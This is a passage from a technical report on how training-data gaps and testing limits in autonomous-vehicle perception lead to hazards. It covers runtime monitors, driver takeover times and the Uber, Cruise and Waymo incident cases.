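Error models are a compromise, since they keep the list of objects, which takes little computation to produce, and add realistic errors to it. Innes and Ramamoorthy, whose work Piazzoni and colleagues discuss, argue that images need not look real, provided that the errors reaching the planner follow the same distribution as in reality. This match can be partly measured. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the precision of each error model with that of the real DETR3D detector over its whole range of settings, where a difference of 0 would be a perfect imitation. The difference was 0.082 for a model that ignores the scene, 0.052 for the best of their more elaborate baselines,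 and 0.038 for their own model. The planner's collision rate was 0.16 to 0.18 percentage points higher with their model's typical errors than with real detections.

These comparisons cover only the conditions in the labelled recordings that the errors come from. For example, Piazzoni and colleagues' 2023 model divides the area around the car into cells, groups objects by how much of them is visible, and estimates how often the detector finds an object for each combination. A combination without data takes the average of its neighbours. The model does not account for light, weather or the class of the object. It would therefore report a wheelchair user at night about as often as any other object in the same place, and a simulation that included one would probably go well.

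Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating an error model would require physical tests to check that the simulated car behaves like the real one. Checking that the errors have the right size and distribution is easier, but it is a weaker form of validation.

### What the modules assume about each other

Engineers usually document the format of the data that passes between modules, but not every property of the data that the receiving module depends on. For example, a detector may give each object a confidence between 0 and 1, and the next module may keep only the objects above 0.5. The planner then treats a pedestrian at 0.51 like one at 0.99, and receives nothing about a pedestrian at 0.49. If the team retrains the detector and its scores shift downwards, the threshold removes more real pedestrians, even though the planner's code has not changed.

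The National Academies committee argues that the best action often depends on the system's uncertainty. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until it can. The planner can only do this if the interface can report "something, perhaps a person". Integration tests rarely reveal that such a category is missing when every test object is easy to identify.

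Assumptions about how each class of object moves can be just as important. A prediction module may treat pedestrians as moving at walking pace and unclassified objects as stationary. If the detector finds a motorised wheelchair but labels it "other", the prediction module predicts that it will not move. Each module then meets its own requirement, and the error lies in the prediction module's assumption about what the detector's labels mean.

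The same can happen with the conditions for using a function. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the steering function relies on a perception module to confirm that the car is on a suitable motorway. They recommend requiring strong evidence before the module confirms this, and checking its output against different kinds of sensor. A test run only on suitable motorways would never reveal the dependence, because confirmation is always correct there.

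### Safety drivers and road miles

Road tests include the real sensors and the real detector, but usually also a safety driver who can take over. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react must begin its response about 23 metres before a pedestrian. If the safety driver brakes at 40 metres, the trial ends 1.2 seconds before the system had to act, and nobody knows whether the detector would have found the pedestrian in time. Engineers can replay the recorded images through the software, but only if somebody selects that intervention for study. If the driver writes only "braked for pedestrian", the team may attribute the intervention to caution and never discover a missed detection.

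Uneventful miles are also weak evidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. In the United States that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to test images, the distance without a death at 95 percent confidence is

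3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. The criterion of covering it without a death is also hard to meet. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of meeting it, and a car with half their fatality rate would have about a 22 percent chance.

Fleets have since grown to that scale. According to a survey of driving data by Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had passed 100 million autonomous miles by early 2026, and Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. But in supervised driving the human corrects some of the car's mistakes, so those miles measure the car and driver together. Software updates also make old miles weaker evidence about the current system. And a fleet's average can hide poor performance on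 one slice of the data, as a test set's average can.

Scenario-based testing is the main reply to the mileage argument. Most miles contain nothing difficult, so engineers list the difficult situations and test those repeatedly, in simulation or on a track. They can then estimate the failure rate per mile as a sum over scenarios:

failures per mile = Σ (occurrences of scenario s per mile) × (probability of failure in s)

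For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. If the car passes 10,000 independent versions of this scene without a failure, the probability of failure is below about 0.03 percent. The scenario then contributes at most 0.3 collisions per 100 million miles. Establishing that bound through ordinary driving would require a billion miles. ISO 21448 follows similar reasoning. Developers divide an overall risk limit into measurable targets for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain in their paper on hands-off driving.

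The saving depends on estimates of how often each scenario occurs, how closely the simulated versions resemble it, and how complete the list is. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. If the same team planned the training data, the list probably has the same gaps as the data. Random miles can expose scenarios that nobody thought to list, which is a good reason to keep driving them and to turn surprises into new scenarios.

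### One network from sensors to path

Developers increasingly train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data into a path. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish several families of these networks. UniAD and VAD keep recognisable modules for tasks such as detection and mapping. Other networks plan without a full description of the scene. Vision-language-action models, such as AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1, build on models that handle both images and text, and can put the reasoning behind a manoeuvre into words.

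Abbaspour and colleagues expect a unified network to lose less information and accumulate fewer errors than a chain of separate modules. That is plausible, since no threshold between detector and planner discards a pedestrian detected with low confidence, and training can adapt the planning to the weaknesses of the perception. But testers no longer have a list of detected objects to compare with the street or add errors to. Hanselmann and colleagues' method needs such a list, and they leave extending the method to a network's internal signals for future work. Simulated tests can no longer skip perception either, so they all depend on how realistic the images are. The verbal explanations of the newest models might provide some of the missing information, but only if tests confirm that the explanations match what determined the path.

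One part of the network can also hide the failure of another. VAD's planned path, for example, hardly changed when researchers blanked its cameras. Tests that compare a planned path with a human driver's are especially likely to miss such failures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on NAVSIM's recorded scenes and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Average distance from the human path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance (−0.36). NAVSIM's combined score, which includes collisions and progress, correlated strongly (0.90). Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum. The paper suggests that small deviations grow in closed-loop driving until the car misses a traffic signal or blocks the road,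 but eight methods are too few to establish this.

A combined score can have its own flaws. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026), an audit of NAVSIM, tested a planner that received no information about its surroundings. The planner matched the human path poorly, but it ranked highest in cases where both it and the reference drive failed in the simulation, because the scoring rule did not penalize failures that the reference drive shared.

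## How the fault becomes a hazard in operation

A car whose detector misses wheelchair users at night can pass every test and go into service. Most of its mistakes will do no harm, because people are hurt only when several things go wrong at once.

### What has to coincide

For the fault to injure someone, the car has to meet a triggering condition, a situation that activates the fault. That person has to be in the car's path, and the error has to last until the car can no longer stop in time. The last barrier, such as a runtime monitor or an attentive driver, also has to fail.

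How long an error can safely last depends on the scene. With the same reaction time and braking as in the safety-driver example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view at 50 metres, the detector can miss her for 1.9 seconds, or 19 frames at ten frames a second, and the car will still stop in time. If she steps out from behind a van at 25 metres, the detector can miss her for only one frame.

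Engineers can write the combination as a product of conditional probabilities:

harm per hour = r × P(person in path) × P(error lasts too long) × P(last barrier fails)

Here r is the number of times per hour that the car meets the trigger, and each probability assumes that everything to its left has already happened. For illustration, suppose the car meets the trigger once in 100,000 hours. In 4 percent of those encounters the person is in the car's path, in half of these the error lasts too long, and the last barrier then fails one time in ten. The product is 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, or one injury in 50 million hours. Only one encounter in 500 ends in harm, and few people notice an error without consequences, so the fault can be active hundreds of times and remain latent.

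Estimating each probability separately under average conditions would be a mistake, because the darkness that hides a wheelchair user from the camera also hides her from the driver. If the driver fails to react in half of these cases instead of a tenth, injuries become five times as frequent with the same detector.

### Exposure in testing and in service

If a car meets a trigger at a constant average rate r, the chance that it meets the trigger at least once in t hours is

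1 − e^(−rt)

If a trigger occurs once in 100,000 hours and the test programme lasts 10,000 hours, rt is 0.1 and the chance of encountering the trigger at least once is about 9.5 percent. The testers would have to drive 300,000 hours to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the detector fails on 40 percent of encounters, the chance of at least one failure during the 10,000 hours is 3.9 percent, and somebody would still have to notice it.

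A fleet of 2,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day drives 20,000 hours daily, matching the hours of the whole test programme in half a day. It encounters the trigger every five days on average, or 73 times a year. The chance of at least one encounter is 18 percent on the first day and 75 percent in the first week. With the probabilities assumed above, the fleet would injure somebody about once in seven years.

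A single vehicle would meet the trigger about once in 27 years, so someone who has ridden in the same car every day for five years has almost no evidence about such a fault. The company might have the evidence, if it records enough to recognise 73 unremarkable encounters a year across its vehicles as the same mistake.

### One model in every vehicle

Vehicles in an automated fleet usually run copies of one model, and copies with the same parameters have the same faults. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so poor night vision in one driver is little reason to suspect it in another.

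Suppose each newly developed model has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular fault. If 2,000 vehicles each had a separately developed model, about 20 would have the fault, and one of those 20 would meet the trigger every 500 days on average. If all the vehicles shared one model, there would be a 99 percent chance that none had the fault and a 1 percent chance that all did. If all did, one of them would meet the trigger every five days on average. The expected number of failures is the same either way, but with a shared model they all come from the 1 percent case.

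Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK defence laboratory Dstl on safety arguments, discuss a similar problem with the sensors of one vehicle. If five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. But if some kind of object never appeared in the training data, all the sensors may consistently fail to identify it, and then the majority vote will be wrong too. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to be less of a problem, because the errors it causes are unlikely to be consistent and so are easier to spot. The same reasoning applies to a fleet, because a second vehicle running the same model at the same junction provides no independent check.

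The hazard is worse when many vehicles meet the same trigger at once. If the trigger is wet snow on the camera, most of the year's 73 encounters may fall on the few days when it snows, even though the average is one every five days. A dozen or more vehicles could then meet it on the same day, before anyone has studied the first case.

Sharing software also has an advantage. What engineers learn from one vehicle applies to all of them, and one update can remove the fault from every vehicle, though it can also introduce a new fault in all of them.

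### Conditions that change after release

The estimates so far assume that the trigger's frequency stays constant. According to the National Academies committee, traditional machine learning similarly assumes that inputs come from one unchanging distribution. Its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution changes, which the committee considers inevitable in real use.

Some changes follow from a company's own decisions. It may extend a service from a city without trams to one with them, or fit the software to a van whose camera sits half a metre higher. Others happen without any such decision. A service that opened in May runs through its first winter, a new kind of scooter becomes popular, or stones gradually scratch the glass in front of the camera. Bloomfield and colleagues add that other parties may change their behaviour, including adversaries who change tactics.

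A software update can change a model's inputs without changing the model. Suppose the camera's supplier releases an update that brightens dark scenes and smooths out the grain. The detector learned from grainy images, so its accuracy at night may fall even though the new images look better to people. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the general problem as unknown dependencies in a "data pipeline", which arise when developers do not use the full pipeline during training.

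Some faults are present at release, while others arise from later changes. The detector that misses wheelchair users at night was faulty from the start, because wheelchair users were always part of its operational design domain. The camera update creates a fault, because no vehicle produced such images before. The tram case falls between these, because the model could never recognise trams, but this became a fault only when the company added streets with trams to the domain.

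The distinction affects what a company could have done. Better data or testing before release might have exposed the weakness with wheelchair users, but no dataset could have included a scooter that nobody had yet designed. When a company controls a change, such as expanding to a new city or updating a camera, it can repeat its verification before the change takes effect. It has to detect other changes during operation.

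The timing of a failure is a poor guide to whether the fault was present at release. A pilot fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would meet a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 driving hours about every 100 days. If the first failure comes in the fourth month, a week after an update, engineers will naturally suspect the update. They can check by running the recorded input through the release version of the software. If that version also fails, and the recording shows something that was already part of the domain at release, the fault was present from the start.

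Moving the fleet to a new area can also make an old fault much more dangerous by making its trigger more common. If the fleet moves to a district around a large hospital, where each vehicle meets a wheelchair user in the dark once every 2,000 hours, the 2,000 vehicles will have ten such encounters a day. Years of driving elsewhere without an accident would be weak evidence of safety in that district.

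### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Any guarantee about a model holds only under stated assumptions about its inputs. Burton notes that a safety argument must also show that these assumptions remain true in operation, a problem he leaves aside. The usual answer is a runtime monitor, which computes a score for each input or output, compares it with a threshold, and starts a fallback if the score is on the wrong side. Bloomfield and colleagues list possible fallbacks, from slowing down or briefly overriding the steering to stopping or abandoning the trip.

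Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor on a system that detects the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checks the operational design domain, in this case using the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejected an image if, for example, the aircraft was rolled more than 10 degrees to either side. The second, an out-of-distribution monitor, detects inputs unlike the training data. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The third checks for signs of error inside the model. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges of values in the detector's last layer when it was right, and the monitor rejected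 an image if its values fell outside them.

They used 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training. The first three columns of figures give shares of all the images. The last column is calculated from them and gives the share of errors among the images that the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate after monitoring |
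|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Inside the model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had read correctly. These false rejections made up 31 percent of all images. The detector was hardly more reliable on the images the monitors accepted than on the full set. On its own, the out-of-distribution monitor did little better than chance. It rejected 19.1 percent of the images and caught errors on 4.1 percent, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9 percent.

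The table somewhat understates how well the domain monitor works, because this monitor is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach even when the detector reads them correctly. Dario and colleagues also used a deliberately simple out-of-distribution monitor to illustrate the principle. It caught far more errors when they degraded the images, although often by rejecting nearly everything. In heavy artificial fog, it rejected 95 percent of images, although the detector was still right on 71 percent. With moderate noise, it rejected every image. With a moderate "frosted" blur, however, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good inputs for use in safety-critical systems.

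A monitor's threshold sets the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Many comparisons avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a random bad case gets a higher alarm score than a random good one (50 percent is guessing). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, points out that a detector in use has a single threshold. It therefore also reports how many normal cases raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalies. For one of its nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC, so a team that chose by AUROC would have picked the detector with more false alarms.

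A false-alarm rate that looks small in a table can make a monitor unusable on the road. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5 percent of frames raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts. This would leave one false alarm in about 90 hours if frames were independent, but whatever sets off the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next, so false alarms would occur more often. The rule also delays the response by half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

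*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the delay before the monitor detects a real change and the average time between false alarms. Its monitor tracks the errors of the software that predicts other road users' paths. These errors can be measured within seconds, as the road users move, without human labelling. This works only for road users that the detector has found, because a person it never detects has no predicted path to compare with the real one.

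A monitor that checks one input at a time can miss a slow change. Each image from a scratched camera may stay within the normal range while the average sharpness falls month by month. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends detecting shifts in the data as a whole as well as single unusual inputs. It also recommends monitoring the sensors, the flow of data between components and the model's response time.

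Researchers disagree about whether monitors should themselves use machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it out of the guards in their example because it could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify. Dario and colleagues agree that monitors based on fixed rules are easier to verify and certify, but point out that vision tasks seldom have a simple alternative to a neural network. A rule can check whether an aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway, but not whether a picture contains a person the detector missed. Learned monitors fill that gap, but they need a second dataset, which has its own shortfalls. They also need maintenance, since any change to the model can make the old threshold wrong.

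### Familiar inputs that the model misreads

A model can make errors on familiar images. A person 40 pixels high and 20 wide takes up less than 0.04 percent of a high-definition image. If the rest shows an ordinary street, the image as a whole will resemble the training data, whoever the person is.

Some data shortfalls cause faults on inputs that closely resemble the training data. If annotators routinely left distant cars unlabelled, the training images contain many distant cars, and the detector has learned to ignore them. If glare coincided with a clear road in the training data, new images with glare also resemble the training images. A monitor that compares new images with the training images has no basis for raising an alarm in either case. It is better suited to detecting conditions that were missing from the data, provided that they change enough of the image.

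In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how well an image's unfamiliarity predicts that a detector will miss people in it. They ran a common detector, YOLOv8, on 2,693 everyday photographs and called an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Three established methods of scoring unfamiliarity predicted which images were unsafe with an AUROC of 52.5 to 54.3 percent, barely better than guessing. On drawings, paintings, tattoos, bad-weather pictures and other unusual images, two of the three improved to 66 to 69 percent.

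Their own monitor learns from the detector's mistakes. They labelled training photographs as safe or unsafe and trained a network to compare the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. If the two do not match, the monitor rejects the image. Its AUROC was 92.9 percent on the everyday photographs. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the accepted images, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor.

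This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed more than 15 percent of the people in images that the monitor accepted as safe. Part of the improvement may also come from the monitor rejecting crowded images, where the detector is more likely to miss at least one person. A car that treated every crowded street as unsafe would be impractical. The share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent in the bad-weather images, and from 29.1 to 34.2 percent across all the unusual images. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 percent for unusual images as well in their conclusion, but their own results contradict this. They have not yet measured how much time the second vision model would add, which matters in a moving car.

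A monitor that learns from a detector's mistakes also needs examples of them. A team with no labelled pictures of wheelchair users at night can't train the monitor on cases where the detector misses them, so the monitor has to generalise from other misses.

### Drivers who have to take over

In many automated cars, the driver is the last barrier. Drivers must watch the road all the time with partial automation, but with conditional automation they may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

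*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event. The 520 mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. The slowest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which shows that people use the time they are given, so it is a poor measure of how fast they can respond.

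In comparisons within the same study, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and people were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over. This effect of practice is a concern for rare faults, because a driver who meets one has probably never had to take over in such a situation.

A request to take over shortened drivers' response time by 0.58 seconds. But if a detector misses a pedestrian and signals no uncertainty, nothing triggers a request, and the driver has to notice both the pedestrian and that the car is not braking. Across all the studies, the average response time was lower without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but the groups are hard to compare because studies without a request tended to use partial automation, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway.

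Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) cite this result in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, and note that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in that experiment follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, about 8 percent of these drivers would need more than 7 seconds. The situation was not urgent, so they might have responded faster in an emergency.

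Researchers most often allow a distracted driver 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short, including an experiment in which drivers had a poor grasp of the situation after 7 seconds. From the studies that recommend a time, they calculate that drivers should have about 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 120 metres in the combined time. A system can give that much warning of the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but not of a pedestrian whom its detector has failed to find at 50 metres.

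Warning drivers earlier and more often also has a drawback. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may dismiss an early request to intervene as a false alarm, and a monitor with a low threshold would produce many such requests. They also mention that long periods of passive watching cause fatigue, so drivers who rarely have to intervene may be less able to do so.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from driving simulators; only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those takeovers were by test drivers, who are trained and paid to watch the road, which may explain part of the difference. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that simulator studies may also overstate how well drivers perform, because participants know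 they are in an experiment. They add that the 2019 analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The studies also concern people sitting in the driver's seat. A remote supervisor could well need longer, because they may first have to find the right video feed and work out where the vehicle is.

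## Cases from autonomous driving

After an automated car hits someone, a gap in the training data is an easy explanation to offer and a hard one to check. Three questions help to test it:

1. Did a learned model misread the scene?
2. Was that kind of scene missing, rare or mislabelled in the training data?
3. Would better data have prevented the outcome if the rest of the system had stayed the same?

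Engineers can check the car's logs to see whether the software misread the scene, because the logs record what it detected and predicted. To find out whether poor training data caused the misreading, they have to examine the dataset, since a detector can also fail in conditions that its training data cover well. To find out whether better data would have prevented the incident, they have to retrain the model and rerun the recording, or at least work out what the car would have done with a correct reading. Better data may also be only one of several changes that would each have prevented the incident.

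In the United States, most of the public evidence comes from two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and companies file a report with it when they recall a product. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update to cars the company owns. The report form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in four of the filings discussed below, Cruise and Waymo described the faulty behaviour and the remedy and entered no cause. None of the four mentions training data, so they leave open whether it contributed to the defect.

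### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, at 39 mph (63 km/h). She was pushing a bicycle across a lit street, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software classified her in the last seconds before impact.

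| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
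| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software failed to predict her path partly because it never classified her as a pedestrian and partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed. It predicted that anything classed as "other" would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would move along the next lane like a vehicle.

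Uber had also not planned for people who cross between intersections. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to guard against false alarms. During the pause, the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over. After it, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also limited how fast the braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's maximum braking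 of 7 metres per second squared. Even without the pause, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph before impact.

The operator looked down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The braking system avoided the collision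 in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The classifier clearly failed, since it was wrong for more than five seconds. According to the NTSB, the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it could not identify her, discarded her tracking history, and could not assign her the goal of crossing there. There is no public explanation of why the classifier failed. Its training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles at night, or there may have been another cause.

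Better data might have saved her, since the software could have predicted her path from her speed if it had classified her correctly and consistently. Even with the same poor classifier, it might have been enough for the software to keep her earlier positions, because an object that moves steadily across the road is on its way to the other side, whatever its class. At 44.7 mph and within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had first detected her 3.5 seconds before the car had to start braking.

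Uber knew about the situation that exposed this fault, people crossing outside crosswalks, and relied on the operator to deal with it. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber also trained its operators for these encounters, using motorised dummies.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a maximum speed of 25 mph and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer paused before emergency braking. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both the classifier and the rules had changed, so the simulation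 does not show which change mattered more.

### Cruise and the bus

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 23 March 2023, one of them drove into the back of an articulated city bus, although its software had detected the bus correctly. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the crash required three events to occur in sequence within seconds. The car detected both sections of the bus, the bus pulled out so that its rear section completely hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down close to the car. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

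A software release on 12 January introduced the fault, 70 days before the collision. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the collision and then recalled the software of 300 units. It reported no other collisions from the same cause.

The answer to the first question is yes, because a prediction was wrong, although the detector worked correctly. Nothing in the filing indicates whether a learned model made the prediction or whether its training data lacked articulated buses that slow down while partly hidden. The dates make a data gap somewhat less likely as the whole explanation. The behaviour began with one release, which suggests that a software change caused it, although that change could have been a retrained model. Two days is also very little time to record and label new buses, retrain a model and test it, so Cruise may instead have fixed the problem by changing a rule or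 restoring an older method.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned an investigation, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the investigation's several timelines into one. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the Cruise car had several opportunities to avoid or limit the harm.

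The woman was crossing against the signal and walked through the taxi's lane first. During the 2.6 seconds she spent there, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. She entered the taxi's lane again 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the braking command came about half a second later.

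After the impact, the software had to decide whether the car should stay where it was or pull over. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving off. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent blamed the software for failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of the car had hit her, and getting the car's own position wrong.

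Training data may have contributed to one of these failures. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and did not classify or track them. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) concludes that the system was "apparently not trained" on images of legs sticking out from under the car. This is reasonable, because such images must be extremely rare in ordinary driving data, but Koopman inferred it from the car's behaviour, using a partly redacted report rather than the dataset.

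Better data could have prevented the dragging if a detector trained on such images had kept the car in place. So could a simple rule that the car must not move after possible contact with a person until someone has checked. The car contacted Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona but didn't wait for them. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen the immediate pullover because city officials had criticised it for blocking traffic. The investigators give no such reason. They found no hardware or software failure; in ISO 21448's terms, the car had functional insufficiencies.

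Cruise stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the affected software dated from October 2021. The fault may therefore have been in service for almost two years before the one known case. Cruise described the trigger as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The company spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations, and said this took so long because the circumstances were rare. It then changed the collision detection software so that the car would have stayed still in the October 2023 crash.

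California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, after officials realised that the company had not drawn their attention to the dragging. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the agency closed that investigation in January 2025 on the basis of the recall. By then Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was in use on public roads. The recall concerned only what the car did after a collision, and NHTSA made no finding on whether the cars had been careful enough before one.

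### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Some of its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to two features acting together. An older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release on 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on.

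The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method might have been safe without that feature. Engineers could have missed the problem if they tested only the part they had changed. The same can happen when one module depends on an undocumented property of another.

The cars had detected the buses, since they slowed or stopped for them, but a later judgement about the situation was wrong. Waymo does not explain whether the new prediction method was a retrained model, or what data went into it. Its remedy was to rank waiting for a school bus above keeping out of another vehicle's way. By Waymo's account, then, the planning logic was at fault. Better predictions would have made the error rarer, but the wrong ranking would have remained in the software.

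In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's monitoring detected this without a police citation, but the company recognised its significance only later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause given in the filing. The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, the last while Waymo was still installing the update. There were no collisions.

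In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The NTSB has its own investigation. Waymo may have correctly identified one cause of the behaviour and missed others, or a later release may have introduced a new one. Either way, its 2025 explanation no longer fully explains why the cars pass school buses.

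### Closed lanes, flooded roads and an officer out of sight

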